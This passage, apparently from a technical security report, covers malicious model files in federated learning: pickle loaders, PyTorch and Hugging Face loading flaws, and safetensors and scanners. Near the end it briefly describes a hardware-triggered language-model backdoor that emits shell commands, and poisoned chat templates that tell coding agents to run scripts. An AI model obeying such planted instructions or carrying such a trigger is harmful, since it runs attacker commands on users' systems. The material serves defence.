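3. The service compares the measurements with the federation's policy, which can include the expected training code.
4. If they match, the service issues a signed token.
5. The program publishes the token, and any other participant can verify it.

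Participants can combine this with a vote. In Intel's *Deploy Federated Learning More Securely with OpenFL*, a central service called the governor sends each client an identifier for the plan, and the clients vote on it before training begins. Each client's enclave also computes a hash of its local data to check that the data match the plan.

A valid token shows that a participant started the agreed program on genuine hardware, but as with attestation in FLARE, that program may still have an unsafe loader. *VerifiableFL* (2024), a proposal for proving claims about how a training job ran, notes that the signed measurement describes the enclave's memory at deployment. If a hostile file arrived in round 50 and ran code inside the enclave, that measurement would not change, so the old token would still verify.

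Intel writes that the governor uses attestation to verify that the code and model "have not changed at runtime". A measurement at startup can't verify that for a program whose loader accepts instructions from other participants. The enclave might even help an attacker who got in through the loader, because the hospital's administrators could not inspect the enclave's memory.

Parvanov and Shah also suggest that a hospital encrypt its data and give the key only to an enclave with a valid token. This would keep the data from a program altered before it started, but code that entered the approved program through its loader could still read the records once it had decrypted them. Attestation therefore works best with a format that carries only arrays, because the code that participants measured at the start is then much more likely to be all the code that runs.

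### Serialization formats in a 2024 survey

Like OpenFL and Flower, many federated learning frameworks avoid pickle. In 2024, Schwermer and colleagues compared the serialization formats of twelve frameworks, relying mostly on the frameworks' own papers and documentation. Eight combined gRPC with Protobuf. Three had pickle among their formats: APPFL (Argonne National Laboratory), FLUTE (Microsoft), and IBM FL.

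| Framework | Formats in the 2024 survey |
|---|---|
| APPFL | pickle, Protobuf |
| FLUTE | pickle |
| IBM FL | pickle, JSON |
| NVIDIA FLARE | Protobuf, FOBS |
| OpenFL | Protobuf |
| Flower | Protobuf |
| vantage6 | JSON |

The survey is best treated as a record of the frameworks at the time it was written. It lists gRPC as Flower's only protocol, but Flower's SuperNodes now use HTTP by default. It lists only JSON for vantage6, which used pickle by default until version 4.0.0. The entries for APPFL, FLUTE and IBM FL may also be out of date, so they do not establish that any of the three still loads pickles from other participants.

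Even an up-to-date list of formats would not answer that question. "Protobuf" would have been a correct entry for FedML, even though its Protobuf messages contained pickled data. An entry for pickle may refer only to files written and read on one machine, where no other participant can access them. Anyone considering one of these frameworks should search its current code for calls that load pickles, including those that load PyTorch and Joblib files, and check whether data from the network can reach those calls.

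That search needs the source code. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bugs in Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks* (Shao, Gao et al., 2023) left out IBM FL because its public repository held only an installable package.

### What a study of 1,119 bugs shows about security

Shao and colleagues classified 1,119 bugs from 17 frameworks, using reports and fixes on GitHub up to 22 February 2023. They classed 11 (1%) as security vulnerabilities and another 7 as privacy leaks. One vulnerability, in PySyft, let an attacker delete or modify other people's objects through an argument that should not have been public. In one privacy leak, a participant using FATE sent intermediate results without encrypting them.

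Shao and colleagues show that such flaws occur in widely used frameworks, and they suspect that privacy leaks are more common than they counted, because leaks are hard to notice. Their study does not show that only 1% of the flaws in federated learning software affect security, because they started from items that developers had publicly tagged "bug". Researchers often report vulnerabilities privately, and these may be published as advisories without getting that tag.

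A pickle loader is also unlikely to appear in a collection like this one. Almost 80% of the bugs caused wrong results or crashes, which users notice and report. Loading a pickle from an honest participant gives the right result, so users have no problem to report.

The sample is also uneven. FATE supplied 733 of the bugs, about two thirds, while FedML supplied one. FATE's share probably reflects its developers' record-keeping at least as much as the quality of their code. FLUTE is missing because it had no suitable items tagged "bug", and vantage6 is not among the 17 frameworks either.

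## Participants who load each other's models

In OpenFL and Flower, a client sends its update to a server and loads only what the server sends back. In other arrangements, clients load files that other clients produced, often on the machine that holds their own private data. NVIDIA FLARE has several workflows like this for organisations that know each other, and some open projects let strangers train a model together this way over the internet.

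### How FLARE's sites test each other's models

A model that works well on hospital A's scans may do badly on scans from hospital B's equipment. FLARE's cross-site evaluation checks for this by running each site's model on the other sites' data. The data stay where they are, so each model is sent to the other sites. NVIDIA's *Cross Site Model Evaluation / Federated Evaluation* describes the result as a matrix of each model's performance on each dataset.

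In one version the server distributes the models. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.workflows.cross_site_eval* (2024) shows the steps:

1. The server asks every participating site for its best model.
2. When a model arrives, FLARE decodes it into an object on the server.
3. The server saves the object to disk using FOBS.
4. The server sends the model to all the participating sites, including the one that made it.
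5. Each site tests the model and returns its measurements in the same type of object that carried the model.

With 20 sites, the server makes 20 × 20 = 400 model deliveries. Twenty of these return a model to its owner, so sites load another site's model 20 × 19 = 380 times. The server loads 20 models and 400 sets of measurements.

In the other version, the server does not handle the sites' models itself. According to NVIDIA's *Client Controlled Workflows*, it only tells each site which model to test and which site has it. The testing site requests the model from its owner, loads the reply and sends the measurements to the server. (The reply probably still crosses the server's network connections, because FLARE's clients do not need to accept incoming ones.) Sites still load one another's models 380 times. A malicious site doesn't have to contact the other 19, because each will request a model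 from it.

Operators can reduce this number. By default every site submits a model and tests everyone else's, but NVIDIA FLARE lets the operator choose which sites submit and which test. If only 5 of the 20 sites submit models and all 20 test them, there are 5 × 19 = 95 loads. If no sites submit models, they test only the global model. In the client-controlled version, that model also comes from a client, which FLARE picks at random unless the operator names one. FLIP, a platform built on FLARE, has a variant that tests only models provided by the server.

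### Swarm learning gives every site a turn as aggregator

In swarm learning, the sites also do the averaging. NVIDIA offers this for federations that do not trust the server, since trained weights can reveal something about the data behind them. The server still sends out the job's settings and watches for clients that crash or stall, but it doesn't receive the weights. A round works like this:

1. The previous round's aggregator picks the next one at random and sends the current weights to all the sites. In the first round, a starting site does this.
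2. Each site loads the weights and trains on its own data.
3. Each site sends its result to the new aggregator.
4. The aggregator loads the results, combines them and updates the model.

After the last round, the final aggregator sends the model to every site by default. If another site holds a better-scoring version from an earlier round, that site sends it out too. FLARE's security overview says instead that the final result stays at the aggregating site, but the workflow guide is more detailed and probably right.

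In most rounds, one other site therefore loads a malicious site's update, and every other site loads it if the malicious site becomes the aggregator. Where privacy is a concern, NVIDIA suggests filtering these exchanges at both the sending and receiving sites. The receiving site's filter, like robust aggregation, would run too late to stop code in an unsafe file.

FLARE also has a simpler workflow called cyclic learning, in which each site trains the model in turn and passes it to the next. The default order is the same in every round, so a malicious site in the middle of the sequence always sends its file to the same neighbour.

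### How many sites a malicious member reaches

Suppose 20 sites run swarm learning for 30 rounds and one of them is malicious. Each round has an independent draw in which all 20 sites, including the malicious one, are equally likely to become the aggregator. An honest site has a 95% chance of avoiding the role in any one round and a $0.95^{30}$, or 21.5%, chance of avoiding it in all 30. On average, the malicious site's updates reach

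$$19 \times (1 - 0.95^{30}) \approx 14.9$$

of the other sites.

That figure covers only the updates sent to aggregators. The malicious site has a 78.5% chance of becoming the aggregator at least once, and when it does, it sends a model to all 19 others. If it never gets the role, the 30 draws fall on the other 19 sites, and its updates reach $19 \times (1 - (18/19)^{30})$, or about 15.2, of them. Combining the two cases gives

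$$0.785 \times 19 + 0.215 \times 15.2 \approx 18.2$$

sites. The chance of being the starting site, which also sends weights to everyone, raises this only slightly.

Even 18.2 may be too low, because the current aggregator's computer runs the draw. A malicious aggregator could pick itself again, or pick the hospital whose data it wants most.

Both averages also leave out what an attacker can do with a machine after taking it over. If the malicious site's first update runs code on the aggregator, that code can swap the next model, which goes to everyone, for a hostile file. The attack could then reach all 19 sites within a single round. A central server has the same weakness because it also sends files to every client.

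| Workflow with 20 sites | Who loads a file from the malicious site |
|---|---|
| Averaging on a central server | the server |
| Evaluation through the server | the server, which then sends its own copy to the other 19 sites |
| Evaluation between clients | the other 19 sites |
| Swarm learning, 30 rounds | about 18 of the other 19 sites, on average |
| Cyclic learning, fixed order | one neighbour, or all 19 if the malicious site comes last and sends out the final model |

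So swarm learning does little to contain a malicious participant. It also makes the aggregator a more attractive target, because that machine now holds patient records. The federation has to secure 20 aggregators instead of one.

FLARE lets an operator choose which sites may aggregate and which may train. A federation could give the aggregator's role to two or three well-protected machines that hold no patient data. This would still keep the weights away from an untrusted server, and the hospitals would no longer load each other's updates. But the hospitals would have to trust whoever runs those machines, much as they would otherwise have to trust the server's operator.

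### The chance that some member is compromised

None of the 20 institutions needs to be dishonest for this to happen. If each has a 2% chance per year that an intruder takes over its training machine, and these events are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

The 2% is an illustrative assumption. At that rate, the chance would be about 10% for 5 sites and 64% for 50.

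The chance that at least one of a hospital's 19 partners is compromised in a given year is 32%. If every intruder knew of a flaw in the shared loader and used it, joining the federation would raise the hospital's own yearly risk from 2% to about 33%. This is an upper limit for the example, because an intruder who wants to encrypt hospital A's files for ransom may never notice the federation.

Hospitals are not really independent of each other. They may employ the same IT company, and the members of a federation all run the same training software. Suppose a shared administrator has access to all 20 machines, and there is a 1% chance per year that someone steals the administrator's password. If the separate 2% risks remain, the chance of at least one compromise becomes

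$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.98^{20} \approx 34\%$$

This is barely higher than before, but the chance of losing all 20 sites in the same year has risen from practically zero to at least 1%.

The 33% estimate can also be too high if the hospitals' risks share a cause. If each hospital's 2% risk came entirely from one shared administrator, all 20 would be compromised together or not at all, and the chance of at least one compromise would be 2%. A safe file format would then hardly help, because the intruder would already be on every machine.

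### What a machine in the middle passes on

A file from hospital A often goes through another machine before it reaches hospital B. If that machine forwards the bytes unchanged, as vantage6's server does with results, B loads exactly what A wrote. The forwarding machine is safe from the file unless it loads it.

When the aggregator averages updates, it reads the numbers in each one, calculates new numbers and writes them to a new file, so instructions hidden in A's file can't be carried into the result. But this protects hospital B only if no code from A's file ran while the aggregator was loading it. If any did, A can control what the aggregator writes next.

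When FLARE's server distributes models for evaluation, it decodes each model and encodes it again without averaging. If a similar server used pickle, and hospital A sent a pickle that called a function and then built ordinary weights, the function would run on the server and the new pickle would contain only the weights. But encoding an object again also preserves any parts that are not weights. Some Python objects store a function and its arguments for a later call, and the server would copy such an object into the new pickle. Averaging would remove it, because only numbers can enter the sum.

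Re-encoding is therefore most useful when the machine relaying the model has a safer loader than the recipients. For example, FLARE fixed its type-name flaw in version 2.7.2. If the server has the fix and some hospitals do not, the server should reject a message with a forbidden type before any other hospital receives it. When sites fetch models from each other, each hospital relies only on its own loader. A federation that cannot upgrade all its members at once has a reason to run evaluations through the server until they have all upgraded.

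Developers sometimes remove a re-encoding step to save memory. At each FLARE client, one process receives messages for the job and passes them to the training program. According to NVIDIA, for some jobs this process used to decode every array and encode it again, which took as much memory as the whole model. Since version 2.7.2, it passes on a short reference instead, and the training program fetches the arrays itself. The download function in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_opt.pt.tensor_downloader* needs only this reference and the name of the machine that has the arrays. The site can therefore no longer inspect the arrays in the receiving process before they reach the training program. This matters little here, because FLARE sends the arrays as safetensors.

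### Training with strangers

Some projects let anyone with suitable hardware help train a large model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run by the company Pluralis Research that produced a language model with 8.6 billion weights. The run used 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and recorded 669 joins and 607 departures. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes another open run, which trained a model with 72 billion weights. Its participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips each.

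Hivemind, an open-source library for such projects, sorts peers into small groups and averages their arrays within each group, cutting the arrays into parts of up to 512 kilobytes. The suggested group size is 16. Different members can average different parts, so up to 15 strangers might load data from a malicious peer in one round.

A newcomer also needs the current weights. Hivemind lets it download them from an existing peer, with no averaging in between. Each peer has a priority for sharing its weights, and newcomers prefer the peer with the highest priority. A malicious peer could presumably give itself a high priority and send its weights to most newcomers.

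Hivemind's documentation explains only part of how this data is encoded. Alongside the arrays, a peer sends a small object containing information such as training settings, and Hivemind encodes this object with MessagePack by default. The best description of how the arrays are encoded comes from Petals, a system built on Hivemind in which volunteers each run a few layers of a large language model. *Petals communication protocol* (Ryabinin, 2023) explains that Petals sends arrays in Protobuf messages and uses two Hivemind functions to convert them to and from bytes.

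A Protobuf message can contain a pickle, as FedML showed. Whether a malicious peer could run code through an array in Hivemind therefore depends on what its `deserialize_torch_tensor` function does with the bytes, and neither Ryabinin nor Hivemind's reference for the averaging module explains that. The reference lists several timeouts for dropping slow or silent peers but no checks on the type, shape or values of the arrays that peers send, though the code may contain such checks. Anyone who plans to open a Hivemind program to the public should read that function first.

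Petals' developers tell volunteers that hosting part of a model "does not allow others to run custom code on your computer". This statement describes their intent, as NVIDIA's security overview did for FOBS, and isn't evidence of how the decoder behaves. They do warn that peers on the public network could recover users' inputs or change the model's outputs, and they recommend a private network of trusted parties for sensitive data.

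Pluralis built an earlier training library on Hivemind and used it to train a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 graphics cards. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, writes that an open system must assume some participants are malicious, and that the run had only a "weak form of verification", which checked the integrity of each node's code. Agora has a gatekeeper that verifies a node's software package when it joins. If that check happens only at admission, a node could pass it and later send messages written by another program, so the peers that receive them still need a safe loader.

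In the Covenant run, each participant uploaded its compressed updates to its own online storage instead of connecting to the other participants. A program called a validator downloaded a sample of the updates and tested whether each one reduced the model's error. It also checked that participants were active and synchronized with the current model. The validator then chose the round's contributors, and all participants downloaded the chosen updates directly from the contributors' storage. Lidin and colleagues scaled the updates so that an unusually large one could not dominate the average.

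These are sensible defences against poisoning, but they work on decoded numbers. Because the participants download the original files, a hostile file that got past the validator would reach all of them unchanged. The file's owner might also be able to swap it after the validator tested it, unless the other participants check that they have the same version. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which describes a similar storage system, notes that the system makes contributions easy to track and timestamps them reliably. Software could use those timestamps to reject a file that changed after the test.

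### What contracts, identity checks and logs can do

Hospitals in a federation can sign contracts that forbid attacks, set deadlines for installing security fixes and allow the other members to expel a hospital. NVIDIA leaves questions such as who owns the trained model to these agreements. FLARE's certificates show which hospital sent a message. When FLARE's server distributes models for evaluation, it labels each with its owner's name, so hospital B can tell that a model came from hospital A even though the server delivered it.

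Hospital staff have good reasons not to attack their partners. An employee who sent a hostile file could lose their job and face prosecution, and the hospital could be sued. These penalties are a credible deterrent only if investigators can find the file afterwards. Code that runs on the receiving machine may be able to delete the local logs, so a federation should store its logs on a separate machine, along with a digest of every file received and preferably the file itself.

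An anonymous participant has much less to lose. In the storage system described above, participants publish the keys to their storage on a blockchain, a shared public record. This links each update to an account but not necessarily to a person, and someone whose account is banned may be able to open another. The Covenant run paid participants for useful work and gave a negative score to those who appeared, from their updates, not to have trained on their assigned data. An attacker would have had to do some real training to be chosen, which costs money. But a file can hold both a useful update and hostile instructions if its format allows instructions, and access to a machine with eight B200s may be worth more to an attacker than the payments.

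A contract does not deter an intruder who has broken into an honest hospital, A, because it does not bind the intruder. The malicious file arrives with A's genuine certificate, and anyone tracing it through the logs will be led to A. The contract can still help if it requires A to report a break-in quickly, so that the other hospitals can revoke A's certificate and stop loading its files.

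## PyTorch checkpoint files: restricted loading, safetensors and scanners

A federation can exchange every update as plain arrays and still load a pickle before training starts or after it ends. Its members also handle checkpoints, which are whole model files, and PyTorch's standard function for saving them uses pickle. People often share these files by download, shared folder or email instead of through the framework's messages, so FOBS's type allowlist and Flower's ban on pickled arrays don't protect against files shared this way.

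### Where whole model files enter

| File | Who writes it | Who loads it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | the project's organiser, or a stranger who published a model | the server, and perhaps every client |
| Saved copy between rounds | the server or a client | usually the same machine, after a crash or restart |
| Final model | the server, or the last aggregator in swarm learning | every hospital, and anyone to whom a hospital gives it |

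Many projects start from a published model because it usually needs less training than one with random weights. The model's publisher then has some of a participant's power without having a certificate or signing a contract.

Saved copies of the model can also carry an attack, even though the machine that loads one normally wrote it. Suppose code from hospital A's update runs on the server in round 12 and replaces the latest saved copy with a malicious file. The operators discover the intrusion, rebuild the server with fixed software, and restore the model from that copy. If their program loads it as an ordinary pickle, the attacker's code runs on the new server.

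A hospital may load the final model on a machine that wasn't used for training, such as one connected to its imaging system. The federation's rules about certificates and open ports don't protect that machine, and the file may stay in use for years after the federation ends.

### What a PyTorch checkpoint contains

Since version 1.6.0, PyTorch has by default saved checkpoints as uncompressed ZIP archives. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* lists the contents:

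| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| `data.pkl` | a pickle of the saved object, without the numbers in its arrays |
| `data/` | the numbers, with a separate file for each block of storage |
| `byteorder` | "little" or "big" |
| `version` | a version number that the loader can use |

Most of a typical checkpoint is raw numbers, and the pickle describes how to assemble them into named arrays. Even a harmless pickle has to call a few PyTorch functions to do this, so a safer loader can't block all function calls.

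PyTorch recommends saving only a "state dict", a dictionary of the model's weights and a few related arrays. The recipient creates the model from its own code and copies the arrays into it. A developer can also save the whole model object, but the loader then has to find and rebuild each class the object uses.

A checkpoint can also reveal numbers that the sender did not mean to share. Several PyTorch arrays can use the same block of storage, and saving one of them saves the entire block. In PyTorch's own example, saving a five-number slice of a 999-number array writes all 999 numbers to the file. A hospital that saved a few values from a table of patient measurements could reveal the rest of the table in the same way. Copying the values into a new array before saving prevents this.

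### What restricted loading permits

PyTorch's restricted loader (`weights_only=True`) still runs the pickle's instructions, but it accepts only functions and classes on an allowlist and imports nothing while loading. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* gives the original allowlist, which covered simple values such as numbers and text, lists and dictionaries, and PyTorch's own types for arrays and their storage.

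The option appeared in version 1.13, in November 2022, but was off by default until version 2.6, more than two years later. PyTorch now uses it unless a program switches it off or supplies its own pickle module. An operator who can't edit the program can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` to impose the restriction on every call to `torch.load`. Another variable turns the restriction off for calls that don't specify the option, so the operator should check that it isn't set.

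A program can run a new version of PyTorch without using the restricted loader. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that flair, a popular text-processing library, explicitly turned the restriction off because its models need classes that PyTorch does not allow. A hospital reviewing training code should search for `weights_only=False` in the libraries it uses as well as in its own scripts.

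PyTorch's error message has the same weakness as the one in FOBS. When the restricted loader rejects a file, the message suggests either switching off the restriction or adding the missing name to the allowlist, but only if the user trusts the source. In a federation, the person reading the message will probably recognise the sender as a partner hospital and carry on. Adding one reviewed name is much safer than switching off the restriction, which lets the file call any function on the machine. PyTorch provides a tool that lists a checkpoint's disallowed names without loading it, but it can miss names that the pickle constructs during loading.

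### Flaws in the restricted loader

A flaw published in April 2025 allowed a checkpoint to run code even with `weights_only=True` in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier (OSV, *CVE-2025-32434*, 2025). OSV scores it 9.3 under CVSS 4. The researcher's report, in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, points out that PyTorch's documentation had described this option as safe, so the flaw also affected people who had followed that advice. PyTorch fixed the flaw in 2.6.0, the version that made restricted loading the default.

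PyTorch fixed another serious flaw, CVE-2026-24747, in version 2.10.0. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the restricted loader did not properly check some of the pickle's instructions and did not check that the declared size of an array's storage matched the data in the archive. A malicious checkpoint could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code that way. The allowlist did not prevent this because the attack exploited errors in how the loader carried out permitted operations.

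| PyTorch version | State of restricted loading |
|---|---|
| 1.13 to 2.5.1 | optional, and open to both flaws |
| 2.6.0 until 2.10.0 | on by default, but open to memory corruption |
| 2.10.0 and later | on by default, with both flaws fixed |

OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) scores the memory flaw 8.8, assuming an attacker who has no privileges but must get someone to load the file. In a federation that loads checkpoints automatically, the attacker might be a participant with low privileges who doesn't need to get anyone to load it. The score would still be 8.8, because CVSS gives "low privileges" and "user interaction required" the same weight, 0.62.

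Version 2.10.0 may not have ended such problems. PyTorch warns that a file can still crash a program under restricted loading and that memory corruption might still be possible. The loader can also return an array that causes trouble later, for example if another part of the program uses its numbers as memory positions without checking their range.

The restriction also applies only to the function it belongs to. PyTorch has a separate loader for `.pt2` files, which contain exported models. *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, March 2026) reported that this loader could fall back to unrestricted pickle and gave callers no way to forbid it. OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) scores the flaw at only 1.9, partly because it assumes the attacker already has local access. That assumption would be wrong for a hospital that opens a `.pt2` file received from a partner. ez-lbz proposed a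 fix, but the project had not responded when the CVE appeared, so an operator should check the current code before accepting this format.

### How a safetensors file works

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. SecurityBrief UK reports that it has since become a project of the PyTorch Foundation. A file has three parts:

1. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header as a whole number.
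2. The header is JSON text. For each array, it gives the name, number type, shape, and the positions where the array's data begin and end.
3. The remaining bytes are the arrays' numbers, with nothing else between them.

The array from the worked example for OpenFL and Flower, `output.weight`, had a shape of (2, 3) and took up 24 bytes. Suppose a model also has an array of two numbers called `output.bias`. The header would be:

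`{"output.weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},"output.bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}`

That is 134 characters. Two trailing spaces pad it to 136, a multiple of eight, and the whole file is 176 bytes long.

| Position in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| bytes 0 to 7 | the number 136 |
| bytes 8 to 143 | the header |
| bytes 144 to 167 | the six numbers of `output.weight` |
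| bytes 168 to 175 | the two numbers of `output.bias` |

The header gives positions relative to the start of the data, which is at byte 144. To load `output.bias`, the recipient decodes bytes 24 to 32 of the data.

The recipient never has to look up or call a function that the sender names. `F32` is one of a short list of number types built into the reader, and the array's name is only a label. The header can also hold free text as metadata, which is harmless unless the recipient's program executes it.

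Even a simple format needs software that checks files strictly. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library in its *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) and found that the library did not properly compare the header with the size of the data, so someone could append other content to a file without making it invalid. The same file could then also be valid in another format. Two programs might read it as two different models, and a hospital could test one model and deploy the other.

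A reader can rule this out by requiring the arrays to cover the data section exactly, with no gaps, overlaps or leftover bytes. In the example, the ranges 0 to 24 and 24 to 32 account for all 32 bytes. The recipient should also compare names, types and shapes with its own model, as it would for arrays received in network messages.

### Harmful values in a safe file

Safetensors preserves whatever numbers it receives, including poisoned ones. In an extreme example, *Weight2Shell* (2026), the security company CertiK trained a language model to request a tool that runs commands, then trained it to suppress the request on one type of chip. Because floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware, the same weights produced no request on an NVIDIA graphics card but led to a shell command on an Apple computer.

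Loading these weights runs no code. The model's output contains a request that the surrounding software carries out. A tumour classifier that returns only a probability gives an attacker no such opportunity, but a language model with access to a hospital's systems might. CertiK recommends auditing a model on the hardware where it will run. Tests on a federation's training machines may miss behaviour that occurs on the clinic's machines.

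Files and text that accompany the weights can also be dangerous. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running language models that does not use pickle. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November. The attacker had altered the chat template, a small script stored in the model file that prepares each prompt, so that the models' replies contained commands or told coding agents to download and run a script. Two files also contained a Windows remote-access program hidden after the weights. A federation that trains language models should review the template as carefully as code.

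### Custom code beside the weights

A safetensors file contains no instructions for using its arrays, so the recipient also needs the code that defines the model. An installed library already includes this code for common designs, but for others the model's author may publish Python files alongside the weights. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to block such files from running when the `trust_remote_code` setting is off.

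In 2026, researchers found several ways around this setting. Three of them, grouped as CVE-2026-44513, affected Diffusers, a library for image-generating models. According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), Diffusers checked the setting in the function that downloads a model, rather than at the point where it loads the code. If the model was already in a local folder, Diffusers skipped the download and therefore also skipped the check.

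This could easily happen in a federation. An organiser might download a model once and copy the folder to every hospital, perhaps because the training machines have no internet access. Each hospital would then load the model from its local folder with `trust_remote_code` off, and any custom code in it would still run.

*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two more flaws with the same root cause. In one, Diffusers requested the model's configuration twice, once for the check and once for loading, and an attacker could change the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between requests. Hugging Face fixed all of these flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the check to the point that all custom code must pass before it loads.

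Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for language models and other kinds of models, had a related flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a single field in a model's configuration file could make versions before 5.3.0 download and run code from an attacker's repository, even with `trust_remote_code` off. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) notes that an ordinary command for loading a model was enough to trigger it. This could happen even if the weights were in a valid safetensors file.

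OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in how version 5.2.0 of the library loaded LightGlue, an image-matching model. The model's own configuration could override the user's choice about whether to allow custom code, so the sender controlled that choice instead of the recipient. FLARE's auto-registration had the same flaw, because a message could add to the list of decomposers that was supposed to restrict it.

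A less severe flaw was still unpatched on 1 September. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 saved a certain Python file from a model's repository before asking the user for permission. If the user refused, Transformers left the file on disk without running it. CERT/CC warns that Transformers might use the saved copy when it later loads a trusted model.

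Hospitals can avoid most of these problems by installing the model's code in advance, as OpenFL's participants do with their workspace. They should also record a digest of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration, and check the files against those digests before loading the model. A digest of the weights alone would not have revealed a malicious configuration file.

### How PickleBall works out what a model needs

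Some published models exist only as pickles, and PyTorch's restricted loader rejects many of them. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to load more of these files without allowing arbitrary calls. It analyzes the source code of the library that produced the model to work out which classes and functions a benign file could need.

In a simplified example from the paper, a library defines a class `Model` with one attribute, a `Tensor`. The `Tensor` class specifies that the loader should rebuild it by calling a function named `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall proceeds as follows:

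1. It starts with `Model`, the class that the user expects to load. `Model` has no special method for rebuilding itself, so PickleBall allows the loader to create it.
2. It adds the types of `Model`'s attributes, here `Tensor`, to a queue, along with any subclasses of `Model`.
3. It takes `Tensor` from the queue, finds the function that rebuilds it and allows the loader to call that function.
4. It adds any further types that the function's arguments need, and stops when the queue is empty.

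A call to a function that runs operating-system commands would fail, because nothing in the library's definition of `Model` requires such a call. PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call. If a file refers to an import that isn't on the import list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This lets it load models that still contain training records that aren't needed for making predictions.

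Kellas and colleagues tested it on 84 malicious models and on 252 benign ones from 16 libraries. They compared it with PyTorch's restricted loader and with two scanners that look for signs of malicious code. The scanners were ModelScan, which Hugging Face uses, and a tool built by Casey and colleagues.

| Tool | Benign models accepted | Malicious models stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 (100%) |
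| PyTorch's restricted loader | 157 (62.3%) | 84 (100%) |
| ModelScan | 236 (93.7%) | 75 (89.3%) |
| Casey and colleagues' scanner | 252 (100%) | 44 (52.4%) |

PyTorch's loader rejected every benign model from four libraries, 95 in total, and accepted every one from the other twelve. A federation can therefore expect to learn from a single test file whether its library works with restricted loading.

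Of the 51 benign models PickleBall rejected, 44 belonged to two versions of YOLO, a family of models for finding objects in images. Many of those files used inconsistent names for the same classes. A hospital that wanted to adapt a YOLO model to find tumours would probably have to convert the file on an isolated machine instead.

The 100% result for malicious models is encouraging, but none of the 84 models was designed to defeat PickleBall. Earlier scans of Hugging Face supplied 82 of them, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to evade scanners. PickleBall's policy for flair permitted 1,186 imports and 62 calls, while the models in the test used only 34 imports and 6 calls. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find a harmful combination among the permitted calls, though they knew of no such attack.

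PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and added less than a millisecond to a typical load. It needs to repeat the analysis only when the library changes. But Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before the analysis would work, so a hospital might need a programmer to set it up.

### Scanners and the files on public hubs

The scanners in that comparison check for functions their developers have listed as dangerous, or for suspicious behaviour when the file loads. They accept more benign models than the restricted loaders because they let through anything they don't flag as harmful. Kellas and colleagues (2025) and Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (*ShadowPickle*, 2026) found ways to evade scanners. The *ShadowPickle* attack also got past PyTorch's restricted loader.

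Pickle remains common on public sites despite these risks. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained a pickle. About 21% offered the model only as a pickle, and these repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month. Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion, though this figure doesn't measure how many people loaded the pickle.

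Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file extension. Casey and colleagues inspected the bytes of files from 4,023 of the most downloaded repositories, sampled a year earlier on 18 March 2024. According to Kellas and colleagues, that study and another produced estimates between 41% and 55%. The three results are close, which suggests that roughly half of popular repositories contained pickle at the time, but the newest figure is more than a year and a half old.

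Kellas and colleagues also analysed 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickles. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file used a function or class that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. This helps explain why library developers turn the restriction off, since some well-known models would otherwise fail to load.

### What carries over to a closed federation

These percentages are a poor guide to what a group of hospitals should expect from each other. A public hub has to accommodate millions of models whose authors chose their own formats years ago. A federation trains one model, and its members know the model's arrays in advance and can agree to accept only one format. *SECURITY.md*, PyTorch's security policy, describes safetensors as the safest option but also the one that supports the least. That restriction hardly matters for a federation that only needs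 to exchange arrays.

If the starting model exists only as a pickle, one member can convert it to safetensors before training begins. The conversion loads the pickle, so it should be done on a disposable machine without patient data or network access. The other members can check the tensor names and shapes in the new file and compare its digest. Conversion removes any code from the file but not any poisoned values, and hostile code in the original could have altered the weights during the conversion.

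A checkpoint saved between rounds needs more than the weights. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for each weight, so a server or client that uses it has to save about three times as many numbers as the weights alone to resume exactly where it stopped. All of these numbers can be stored in safetensors, and the round number and settings can be stored in JSON. Convenience is the main reason to save the whole training program's state as a pickle.

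Scanners are less useful to a federation than to a model hub, because a federation can forbid pickle, while a hub can't do so without losing much of its collection. A scanner might help a member decide whether to use an old file at all, but a clean result isn't enough reason to load that file where patient records are accessible. PickleBall depends on knowing which class a file should contain, which suits a federation well, but members who know the class can usually exchange its arrays instead and avoid pickle.

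The flaws in PyTorch and Hugging Face's libraries all apply to federated learning. They may matter more there, because a malicious participant often knows which versions the other members run, while someone who uploads a file to a public hub has to guess. The members should agree on a minimum version of each library.

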